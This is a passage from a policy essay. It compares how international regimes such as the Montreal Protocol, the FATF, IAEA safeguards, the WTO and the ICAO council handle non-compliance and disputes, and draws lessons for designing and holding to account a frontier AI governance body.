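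The Meeting of the Parties elects ten countries to the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, according to the *Non-compliance Procedure* from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. A case begins when a country complains about another, when the secretariat raises a concern, or when a country reports itself. The Committee investigates and makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties decides. According to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), the Meeting can provide money, technology and training; issue a caution; or suspend rights, such as the right to trade in the chemicals the Protocol controls.

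A country whose case is before the Committee can join the discussion, but it cannot help draft or adopt the recommendation, even if it is a member. The rule mattered at the August 1995 meeting, where two of the nine members attending, Russia and Bulgaria, were among the countries under discussion, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (1995).

The accused member is excluded from the Committee, and it cannot block the decision alone in the Meeting of the Parties, because the Meeting can decide by a two-thirds vote when it fails to reach consensus. If a frontier AI body copied the Committee without this voting rule, excluding the accused member would achieve little because it could still veto the final decision.

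In May 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending its production and use of CFCs and several other chemicals. It had stayed within its limits until then mainly because its industry had collapsed. It asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union had ratified the original treaty, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond Russia's control. Werksman points out that Russia had itself ratified the stricter London amendments soon after the Soviet Union dissolved.

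The Committee treated Russia's warning as a case of self-reporting, although Russia had not called it that. The two sides could not agree on monitoring or trade, so the Committee sent its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's full agreement. The Meeting adopted them largely unchanged in December. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could export the chemicals only to certain former Soviet republics, had to ensure that those republics did not resell them elsewhere, and had to report on its progress every year. The parties recommended international aid, but made the payments depend on Russia settling with the Committee any questions about its reports or conduct.

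Werksman writes that the parties adopted this decision over Russia's objections. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that they adopted all the decisions by consensus, but also summarises a speech in which Russia's delegate attacked the proposed export limits. Both accounts could be true if Russia criticised the decision without formally objecting. Russia had little to gain from a formal objection, because the other parties could have called a vote.

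Russia missed the deadline. In 1996 it used 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, and it later told the parties that it expected to remain in breach until at least 2000, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. In 1998 a World Bank initiative raised money to compensate Russian producers for closing down, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. The head of UNEP said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The factories stopped production at the end of 2000, so Russia in effect took the five extra years that the parties had never formally granted.

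It is hard to tell how much of this the procedure achieved. The Protocol's technical experts noted in 1995 that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out, because Russian companies that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt and thousands of people would lose their jobs. But the procedure did give donors a plan to pay for and a way to check progress. Russia also had reasons to cooperate. If it had left the treaty, it could have lost its export markets, because parties must not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

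The case supports Chayes and Chayes on the cause of the breach, since Russia plainly lacked money. The remedy drew on both theories, because the parties offered help and made it conditional. Downs and his colleagues, writing while the case was still open, called the Protocol shallow, partly because most CFC cuts came before countries ratified it. That may be fair for rich countries whose companies already had substitutes to sell, but the treaty was deep for Russia in 1996.

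### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty and no court, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. About 40 governments and regional organisations belong to it, and regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries. The members' Plenary usually meets three times a year and decides by consensus.

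The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks compliance through peer review, in which experts from other countries assess a government against agreed standards. They study its laws, spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and banks, and write a report. They grade the country's laws against the FATF's 40 recommendations, and separately grade how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes. A country with a strict law against money laundering can therefore do well on its laws but badly on results if it never prosecutes anyone.

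The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its grey list, which means they have agreed to fix the problems by set dates while the FATF monitors them closely. The black list is for the worst cases, which for several years have been North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as restricting banking ties.

Consensus in the FATF does not seem to give a single government a veto. Turkey, a member since 1991, called its grey-listing in October 2021 undeserved but could not stop it. According to news reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed listing Pakistan in February 2018, but China and Saudi Arabia gave way, and Turkey could not block the listing alone. Press reports said that blocking it required three objectors. If so, the FATF's consensus is closer to a very large majority than to the strict rule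 that has paralysed the OSCE.

The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks treat a listing as a warning. They ask more questions and delay payments, and some close accounts. The European Union generally adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, which requires European banks to make extra checks. In the formula, these reactions are an outside loss that the FATF triggers by publishing a country's name.

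The best-known estimate of that loss comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The exact size of this very large effect is open to doubt, partly because countries often join the list when investors have other reasons to leave. On the day the FATF listed Turkey, for example, the Turkish central bank cut interest rates by two percentage points despite high inflation. An earlier study of banking flows by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no consistent effect from FATF blacklisting.

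Governments nonetheless act as if being on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list hurts them. While Pakistan was on it, from 2018 to 2022, it worked through 34 required actions, rewrote much of its financial crime law, and convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Listing clearly leads governments to change their laws and sometimes affects whom they prosecute.

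There is much less evidence that pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduces money laundering. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, which the FATF's standards require. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich democracies such as the United States. A likely reason is that the havens, unlike the rich democracies, had faced blacklists.

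In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to identify the real owners of companies. The country's other grades kept it off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Banks would be very unlikely to treat the United States as a risky place to send dollars, whatever the FATF published.

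Russia is the hardest case the FATF has faced among its own members. In June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other members barred Russia from leadership posts and from decisions on standards, peer reviews and membership. In February 2023 they suspended it, the first time they had suspended any member. Russia can no longer attend meetings, but it must still meet the standards and pay its contributions. The FATF has not publicly explained how it dealt with Russia's objection.

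The FATF suspended Russia's membership, which excludes it from meetings. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to also put Russia on one of its lists, a penalty that other countries fear and that would affect far more banks. By the end of 2025 members had not agreed to do so, and news reports named China and India among those opposed. The suspension had no visible effect on the war, but any effect would be hard to detect because Western governments had already imposed much heavier sanctions.

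### IAEA safeguards and Iran

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of inspections and accounts for nuclear material. Each government declares what material it has, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. They also seal containers, install cameras, and wipe surfaces for particles that can reveal secret enrichment. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

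If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting and report it to the UN Security Council. It can also cut technical assistance. Suspending the country's membership rights takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, on the Board's recommendation. An accused country can vote in the Board if it has a seat there. In March 2022, Russia voted against a Board resolution on its attacks on Ukrainian nuclear sites, which passed by 26 votes to 2. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that the IAEA only refers violations, which leaves enforcement to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

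Majority voting makes it easier for the IAEA Board to act, but politics still affects its decisions. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. A year later it found Iran in non-compliance for hiding a much larger programme for 18 years, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council.

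The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from December 2006, but Iran kept expanding its enrichment program, from fewer than 200 centrifuges enriching uranium in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed by 2013. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement, after American and European restrictions on its banks and oil sales had caused much more damage than the UN measures. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. A government has little reason to comply if it expects the penalty to return anyway.

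On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. If the Board had needed consensus, it would not have made the finding. It did not immediately refer Iran to the Security Council, which left time for diplomacy.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. There is no good evidence that the vote caused the attacks, which Israel had long prepared. But Iran accused the IAEA of helping to justify them and suspended cooperation in early July. By the end of 2025 inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment sites, and the IAEA could not confirm where Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was. The IAEA lost much of its access when it most wanted to inspect,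 as the CSCE did after suspending Yugoslavia.

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement contained a way round the veto. A party that believed Iran was in serious breach could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite opposition from Russia and China. The procedure ensured that the penalty would be imposed, but its effect still depended on states applying it. Russia and China called the return invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions.

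### What would make a frontier AI developer's government comply

Nearly all of the relevant conduct in frontier AI takes place inside a few companies, which is less true of greenhouse gases and uranium, though they are often in private hands too. A company can gain from skipping a test, but the body penalizes its government. The threat of a penalty therefore works only if the government knows what the company is doing and can pressure it to comply. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have the same problem with banks, so they grade how well each government supervises its banks.

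Trager and colleagues want to apply this method to AI by certifying countries instead of companies and rewarding certified countries with access to foreign markets. National regulators would deal with the developers, so the host government would not have to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. This would make membership easier for the United States and China to accept, but it would also help regulators protect their own industries.

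The body could grade members separately on law and practice, as the FATF does. To grade practice, peer reviewers could ask whether a regulator has ever delayed a release, how quickly it passed on reports of serious incidents, and whether its staff could repeat a developer's tests. Reviewers could start with companies' answers to the OECD's questionnaire, but only if somebody checked them. Some duties would need clearer wording before anyone could grade them. "Adequate testing", for instance, could mean two days of automated questions or three months of attempts to make a model misbehave.

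Detection is likely to be a bigger problem than in the nuclear case. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find years later, whereas a company can delete an embarrassing test result without leaving a physical trace. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim outside OpenAI that could report it, but when a model does something dangerous inside its developer's own systems, only the developer may know. The table shows that if outsiders would detect only one breach in five, a penalty of 40 cannot deter a breach that brings a gain of 10, however reliably the body acts.

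Large training runs are relatively easy to detect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that they need huge data centres and chips whose supply chain is more concentrated than that for nuclear material, with only one to three companies at many steps. Inspectors could therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He adds that the argument would weaken if developers learned to train models with much less computing power or to spread the work over many sites. Even now, inspectors can learn little from the size of a data centre about how carefully a developer tested its model. Legal protection for employees who report testing breaches, including to the body itself, would probably help more by improving detection than larger penalties would by compensating for poor detection.

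A frontier AI body would also have to be strictest with its most powerful members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by not requiring safeguards in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. A frontier AI agreement could hardly make the same exception for the United States and China. The closest precedent, the FATF's experience with the United States, is not encouraging.

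Members can impose very unequal losses on each other. Suppose a country that imports most of its AI would lose 40 units if it were excluded from chips, foreign markets and shared research, while the United States would lose only 8. If others detect 80% of breaches and the body always acts on them, the expected loss from a breach is 32 for the importing country and 6.4 for the United States, so a gain of 10 from a breach would tempt only the United States. China and the United States can hurt each other through trade, but each would decide for itself when to do so, and might use a finding by the body as an excuse for restrictions it wanted anyway.

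Some penalties would also harm the countries that impose them. If members stopped sharing incident warnings with China, a Chinese laboratory might repeat an accident that others already knew how to avoid, and the other members might not hear about the next Chinese accident in time. It would be safer to take away a member's committee seats, its right to nominate officials or its share of joint research money, and always keep the warning channel open.

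The founders could write some automatic penalties into the treaty. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that owes two years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the country's control. A frontier AI body could similarly suspend the vote of a member whose incident report was six months late. Automatic penalties work for missed deadlines, which are easy to verify, but less well for questions that require judgment, such as whether a regulator took a warning seriously.

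For those questions, an expert committee could hear the government concerned and then publish its finding, unless every other member agreed to block publication. The finding need not carry a penalty, because investors, insurers and foreign regulators could react to it as banks do to the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. Even a government that could veto all the body's other decisions could not prevent that. The government could still refuse to give the committee information, so the treaty should also let the committee publish that refusal.

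## Settling disputes without a binding judgment

If a government admits that its incident report was late, it is in non-compliance because it has fallen short of a duty it accepts. If it replies that the incident was too minor to report, there is a dispute about the facts or the parties' duties. Somebody then has to work out who is right before anyone can sensibly offer help or impose a penalty.

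Russia announced in advance that it would miss a deadline under the Montreal Protocol, so its case was one of non-compliance rather than a dispute. The secretariat can raise a case of non-compliance, and every member has an interest in the outcome. The governments involved in a dispute can usually settle or drop it without asking anyone else. If China complained that an American developer had concealed an accident, then dropped the complaint in return for chips, other countries might never learn what had gone wrong. A frontier AI treaty should therefore require the two sides to tell the secretariat about any settlement that affects safety.

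### Steps short of a judgment

Under most treaties, settling a dispute begins with consultation between the two governments. WTO rules normally give them 60 days for this before the complainant can ask for a panel. If they won't meet, a third party can offer its good offices by carrying messages or arranging talks. Algeria did this for Iran and the United States during the hostage crisis, and those talks led to their claims tribunal. A mediator also proposes terms.

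Mediation has sometimes worked where a binding award failed. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands near the southern tip of South America. Argentina rejected the award, and by December 1978 the two countries were close to war. They then accepted the Pope as mediator, and in 1984 they signed a treaty that left the islands with Chile but limited its rights in the surrounding sea. Argentina's military government had fallen in the meantime, so the mediation was not the only reason for the agreement.

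Fact-finding, or inquiry, deals only with what happened. In October 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The two governments asked five admirals from different navies to investigate. Most concluded that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid £65,000 in compensation. A similar question of fact would arise if a government denied that an AI agent from one of its developers had broken into a foreign network.

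In conciliation, a commission looks at both the facts and the law and recommends a settlement. Australia had excluded its sea boundaries from binding settlement under the law of the sea convention, but the convention still required it to take part in conciliation when Timor-Leste asked for it in 2016. The two countries signed a boundary treaty in March 2018, although Australia was also under pressure over allegations that it had bugged Timor-Leste's government offices. This may be the most useful precedent for host governments that refuse to go to court, because a reluctant state had to take part but could still have rejected the commission's recommendations.

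Expert determination puts a technical question to a specialist, and the parties usually agree beforehand to accept the answer. India and Pakistan's 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers provides for it, and in 2007 a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, settled their disagreement over India's Baglihar dam by approving most of the design and requiring some changes. Arbitration can also cover legal questions. The award is as binding as a court's judgment, but only on governments that have agreed to arbitrate, either for one case or for a class of future cases.

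| Step | What it produces | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An agreement, or nothing | Either party |
| Good offices | Contact between the parties | Either party |
| Mediation | Proposed terms | Either party |
| Fact-finding | A report on what happened | Either party at the start; later, whoever holds the evidence |
| Conciliation | A recommended settlement | Either party, unless the treaty makes attendance compulsory; both can reject the result |
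| Expert determination | An answer to a technical question, usually binding | Either party before it consents |
| Arbitration by consent | A binding award | Either party before it consents |

WAICO's treaty provides only for consultation. A stronger treaty could let either side start fact-finding or conciliation on its own after a deadline, so that a government couldn't avoid an investigation by prolonging talks.

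### Trade panels that the loser could block

Under the GATT, a government whose consultations failed could ask the members for a panel of three or five trade experts. The panel wrote a report much like a court judgment, but the report had legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government was a member, so it could block the report.

Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints that governments filed from 1948 to 1989. Only 88 led to a ruling, and 68 of those rulings favoured the complainant. They measured success across the valid complaints whose outcome they knew: 67 that won a ruling, 63 that the defendant settled or conceded, and nine that the complainant abandoned despite having what the researchers judged to be a good case.

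| Period | Valid complaints | Fully satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1959 | 38 | 28 | 9 | 1 | 97% |
| 1960s | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1970s | 19 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 95% |
| 1980s | 75 | 43 | 18 | 14 | 81% |
| Total | 139 | 83 | 40 | 16 | 88% |

The overall rate of 88% is probably somewhat too high. Complainants abandoned another 18 cases under pressure, and Hudec and his colleagues knew too little about these to judge whether they were valid. If all 18 were valid, the rate falls to 78%. In nine of the full successes, the defendant removed the trade barrier for reasons that had little to do with the complaint. The rate also includes partial successes, unlike the lower GATT figures that Posner and Yoo debated with their critics. Even so, the system did much better than one might expect, given that any loser could veto the verdict.

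One reason the researchers suggest is that a government sometimes prefers to lose, because it can then remove a trade barrier that its own voters like and blame the GATT. The same governments also faced each other repeatedly. The United States or the European Community and its members took part in 190 of the 207 cases, and a government that blocked a report against itself could expect others to block reports in its favor.

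Members never acted on 17 of the panel reports, usually because the two sides had settled after reading them. A report could therefore end a dispute without becoming binding. The veto still caused long delays. For four years, the United States blocked a ruling against its tax breaks for exporters, then replaced the law with one that left much of the problem in place.

Power also mattered more as the cases became harder. All seven failures that followed a ruling came in the 1980s, and the United States was the defendant in four of them, including one over restrictions on Nicaraguan sugar. In six of the nine valid complaints that were abandoned, a government had imposed an illegal trade barrier to force a concession and lifted it only when the complainant gave in. Hudec and colleagues attribute part of the decline to growing confidence in the system, which led governments to challenge measures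 that had strong political support in the countries that imposed them. Disputes over a leading AI developer would probably resemble these harder cases.

### Reverse consensus and the end of appeals

In 1995 the WTO reversed the GATT's rule that any member could block a panel. A defendant can still refuse the first request for a panel, but the second succeeds unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to reject it. Panel reports are also adopted unless every member agrees to reject them. India refused China's first request for a panel on solar and technology goods in May 2026 but could not stop the second the following month (EIN Presswire, *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*). Twelve other members reserved the right to take part in that case, which makes it harder for two large powers to settle at everyone else's expense.

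Governments that gave up their veto received a right of appeal in exchange. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Governments still appointed the members by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment. The United States complained that the members were creating obligations nobody had agreed to, and it blocked new appointments until, on 11 December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal. Other governments shared some of the American criticisms, for example that appeals took longer than the rules allowed, but they wanted to repair the body.

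On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal from 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The group had made the proposal 102 times, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. Brazil will get its panel if it asks again, but the United States could then appeal the panel's ruling.

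A report under appeal cannot take effect until the appeal ends, so the losing government can now regain its old veto by appealing to a body with no judges. Governments had done this 25 times by September 2026, including four times in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many others let the report take effect without appealing. China and Turkey have repeatedly postponed a decision on a July 2026 report about electric vehicles while they look for a settlement, much as governments did under the GATT.

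Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. Members brought 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year. The WTO numbers its cases, and Brazil's is number 646, so members must have brought around 590 in the first 25 years, or about 24 a year. The system is clearly doing less than it did, though the loss of appeals is probably not the only cause, since the largest economies have also turned to tariffs and direct bargaining.

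Some WTO members have restored appeals among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020 with 19 participants, they agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the award. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the membership to 62, covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That count includes both the EU and its 27 countries. China, Japan and Britain belong, but the United States and India do not. The arbitrators for each appeal are drawn at random from a pool of ten, and they issued their first award in December 2022 (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*).

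Pelc's *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* treats the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a way around a member that blocks everyone else. The MPIA covers only disputes between participants, so Brazil cannot use it against the United States, which has not joined. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years. In October 2026, WTO members discussed the simpler option of making panel reports final.

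The GATT's record suggests that a frontier AI body could settle many disputes with reports that the losing government is free to reject, as long as the governments involved need each other's cooperation. Adopting reports automatically would help only if no member could veto the appointment of the panel members who write them. To prevent such vetoes, the founders could let panel members stay until their successors are appointed, or choose them by lot from a list agreed on at the start. A government could still ignore the outcome, but it would have to do so openly.

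### Asking questions and demanding inspections

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a compliance committee of 12 experts, designed to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Governments cannot bring complaints against each other. The committee can open a case on its own only over a clear failure, such as a missing climate target or report. It needs a country's consent to examine information that is persistently inconsistent with the rules, and it cannot judge whether a target is ambitious enough. It can arrange talks, help a country find money and recommend a plan. A similar committee would suit members of an AI body that report late because they have few staff, but it would give an importing country no way to contest a developer's tests.

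Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another member's conduct can ask it for clarification and must get a reply within ten days. If the reply is inadequate, the executive council can ask for more and call on experts. In October 2021, 45 governments used the procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own and did not give them the explanation they wanted. A deadline alone therefore does little to produce a useful answer, although an evasive reply can strengthen the case for an inspection.

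The convention also has a procedure for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that no government has yet requested. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the council's vote on whether to stop one. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Afterwards the council considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

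Governments have found it easier to invite inspectors into their own country than to impose them on another. After the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to send its own experts. They took samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but did not say who was responsible. Russia could not prevent the visit because the evidence was in Britain. If a foreign AI agent attacked a country's hospital network, that country could likewise invite investigators without the consent of the developer's government.

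### Flight MH17: diplomats as judges

In July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, in March 2022. They relied on the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The ICAO council consists of 36 governments, represented by diplomats and aviation officials. It decides disputes by majority, and the parties to a case cannot vote. In the MH17 case, the council first confirmed that it had jurisdiction, as the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* announced. In May 2025 it found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. This was the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between governments.

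Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It contested the council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, findings of fact and procedure (AP, 2025). It argues, among other things, that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict (The Moscow Times, 2025). This is the first appeal from the council on the merits, because earlier ones concerned preliminary questions such as jurisdiction (Foysal, 2025, *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*). The court had not decided the case by December 2025, when Foysal was writing. It took two years to decide the narrower appeals about Qatar's airspace, so a judgment before late 2027 would be quick.

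The ICAO council had good evidence, including years of work by Dutch investigators. But several of its members had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so Moscow can easily call the ruling political. The right of appeal partly answers that objection. A frontier AI body without such an appeal would have more reason to leave findings of fact to experts who do not take instructions from governments. It would also have to exclude the parties from the decision, as ICAO does.

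### Which step suits which AI dispute

Expert determination suits a dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold, provided the threshold is easy to measure. Most of the proposed agreements reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, but once governments have chosen one, an expert can check a developer's records against it.

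Even then, the parties may disagree about what to count. Some researchers would count only the computing used for a model's initial training, while others would add the computing used to refine it afterwards. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ calculations, and a developer used 8 × 10²⁴ for initial training and 4 × 10²⁴ for refinement. The model is 20% below the limit on the narrower count and 20% above it on the broader one. An engineer can establish both numbers but has no authority to decide which one applies under the treaty. That is a legal question, so it should go to conciliation or arbitration.

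Thresholds based on what a model can do are harder to judge. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of AI capabilities as immature, partly because rewording a question can significantly change the result. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Two competent teams could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same model has crossed a threshold.

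The treaty would need to specify the tests and who has to prove what. An inconclusive test would trigger the extra duties if the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, but not if the complaining government must show that the model is above it. Host governments will probably want the burden of proof to fall on the complaining government, since so many tests are inconclusive.

The question for the experts should also be narrow. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers asking an expert council whether it is safe to relax an agreed limit on AI training. Governments might reject the council's answer because their tolerance for risk differs from the experts', or because they give more weight to unemployment than to losing control of AI. They would have less reason to reject an answer about whether a model had broken into a particular test network.

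Fact-finding suits disputes about whether someone reported an incident. If the treaty allowed 72 hours for reporting, investigators could use logs and messages to establish when the developer noticed the problem and when its government passed on the warning. The developer holds most of those records, so the treaty should require it to keep them and let investigators draw conclusions if any are missing. Whether the incident was serious enough to report is a question of interpretation, which consultation may be enough to settle, particularly if the secretariat publishes the outcomes so that later cases start from a shared understanding.

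Conciliation is too slow for a dispute over whether an inspection demand was proper, which needs an answer within hours. The chemical weapons procedure fits better because the inspection goes ahead and the argument about abuse comes later. But an inspector who copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would have taken the whole product, and a later finding of abuse could not undo that. The first visit could therefore be limited to preserving records and interviewing staff, and a small panel could decide within days whether inspectors may examine the model itself.

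Disputes about secrecy are the hardest to settle, because a government can say that even explaining its secrecy would reveal too much. WTO panels ruled in December 2022 that national security did not justify American steel tariffs. The United States replied that only it could judge its own security, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. It would probably take the same position on a request for a developer's test results. It might at most accept a single expert from a list agreed in advance, who would read the material on government premises and report only whether the claim of secrecy was reasonable.

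Inspectors can also leak what they have seen. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a separate commission for disputes over breaches of confidentiality. In an AI case, the developer would mainly want compensation, so the body could agree in advance to arbitrate compensation claims up to a fixed sum. That would cost the body little if its inspectors were careful, and it would give host governments one less reason to keep inspectors out.

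## Holding the body to account

Arbitration would help a developer whose secrets an inspector had leaked, but most other ways of settling disputes are open only to governments. A hospital that lost access to a model because of the body's advice would need its own government to take up the complaint. If that government had supported the advice, the hospital would have nobody to turn to.

### The parts of accountability

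Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An accountability arrangement has to specify who answers to whom, by what standard and with what consequences. For example, if the director of a frontier AI body issues an alert about a model, she might answer to the council, which would judge the alert by the treaty's definition of a dangerous capability and could withdraw the alert or dismiss her. Without that definition, the council could dismiss her for an alert that was sound but inconvenient.

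McKee and his co-authors distinguish answerability, which is only a duty to explain, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. A council that published full minutes would be answerable, but it would be accountable only if somebody could use the minutes to get a bad decision changed.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) also separates accountability from checks and balances. A check prevents an action, whereas accountability operates afterwards, although the prospect of a penalty can deter people in advance. On this definition, a veto is a check. It lets a government stop decisions it dislikes, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable for a harmful decision that every member accepted, or for a warning that the body ignored.

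People also disagree about who is entitled to an explanation. Some think an organisation should answer to those who gave it its powers, and others think it should answer to those its actions affect. World Bank officials can therefore believe they are fully accountable because they answer to the governments that fund the Bank, while campaigners believe the Bank is accountable to nobody because it does not answer to the villagers its projects displace.

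It would not work well for the body to answer only to governments or only to everyone it affects. Governments may not care about harm to foreigners, but "everyone affected" is too large a group to organise, and in frontier AI it could include most people alive. Grant and Keohane point out that giving everyone affected a say would give anyone who buys petrol a say in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

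### What remains without a court

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that hold powerful organisations to account in world politics. The last column of the table applies them to a frontier AI body with no court.

| Mechanism | How it works | In a frontier AI body without a court |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers discipline their staff | Remains |
| Supervisory | Member states control the organisation and its head | Remains, mainly for influential members |
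| Fiscal | Funders demand reports or withhold money | Remains, mainly for large contributors |
| Legal | Courts enforce formal rules | Missing, except in national courts that review what governments do |
| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Weak, though insurers and regulators could stop relying on the body's tests |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge the work | Remains if national institutes can repeat the tests |
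| Public reputation | Bad publicity costs prestige and support | Remains if the body publishes enough for outsiders to judge it |

Six of the seven accountability mechanisms still apply in some form. This fits Grant and Keohane's claim that international organisations are more accountable than critics think, and in general more accountable than companies, campaign groups or informal networks of officials. But the strongest mechanisms, supervision and funding, mostly serve powerful states. Small countries and their citizens seldom have the means to use them.

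Member states can use their supervisory powers to punish an official for doing the job. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) mentions José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who clashed with the United States over inspections of chemical facilities. In April 2002 the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year, a tribunal for the staff of international organisations upheld parts of his complaint and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. A director of a frontier AI body who pressed for access to an American or Chinese laboratory would face a similar risk. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct confirmed by an independent panel, would reduce that risk.

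Peer review and publicity are more widely available, and they can correct mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation, the Brent Spar, with 5,000 tons of oil on board. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's much lower estimate, and Greenpeace admitted its error. National AI institutes could check an alarming test result from the international body in the same way. But publicity can also make an organisation timid. Grant and Keohane suggest that the World Bank, after years of criticism over large dams, became reluctant to build even useful ones. A director mocked by the press for a false alarm might wait too long before issuing another warning.

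### Giving notice, reasons and a hearing

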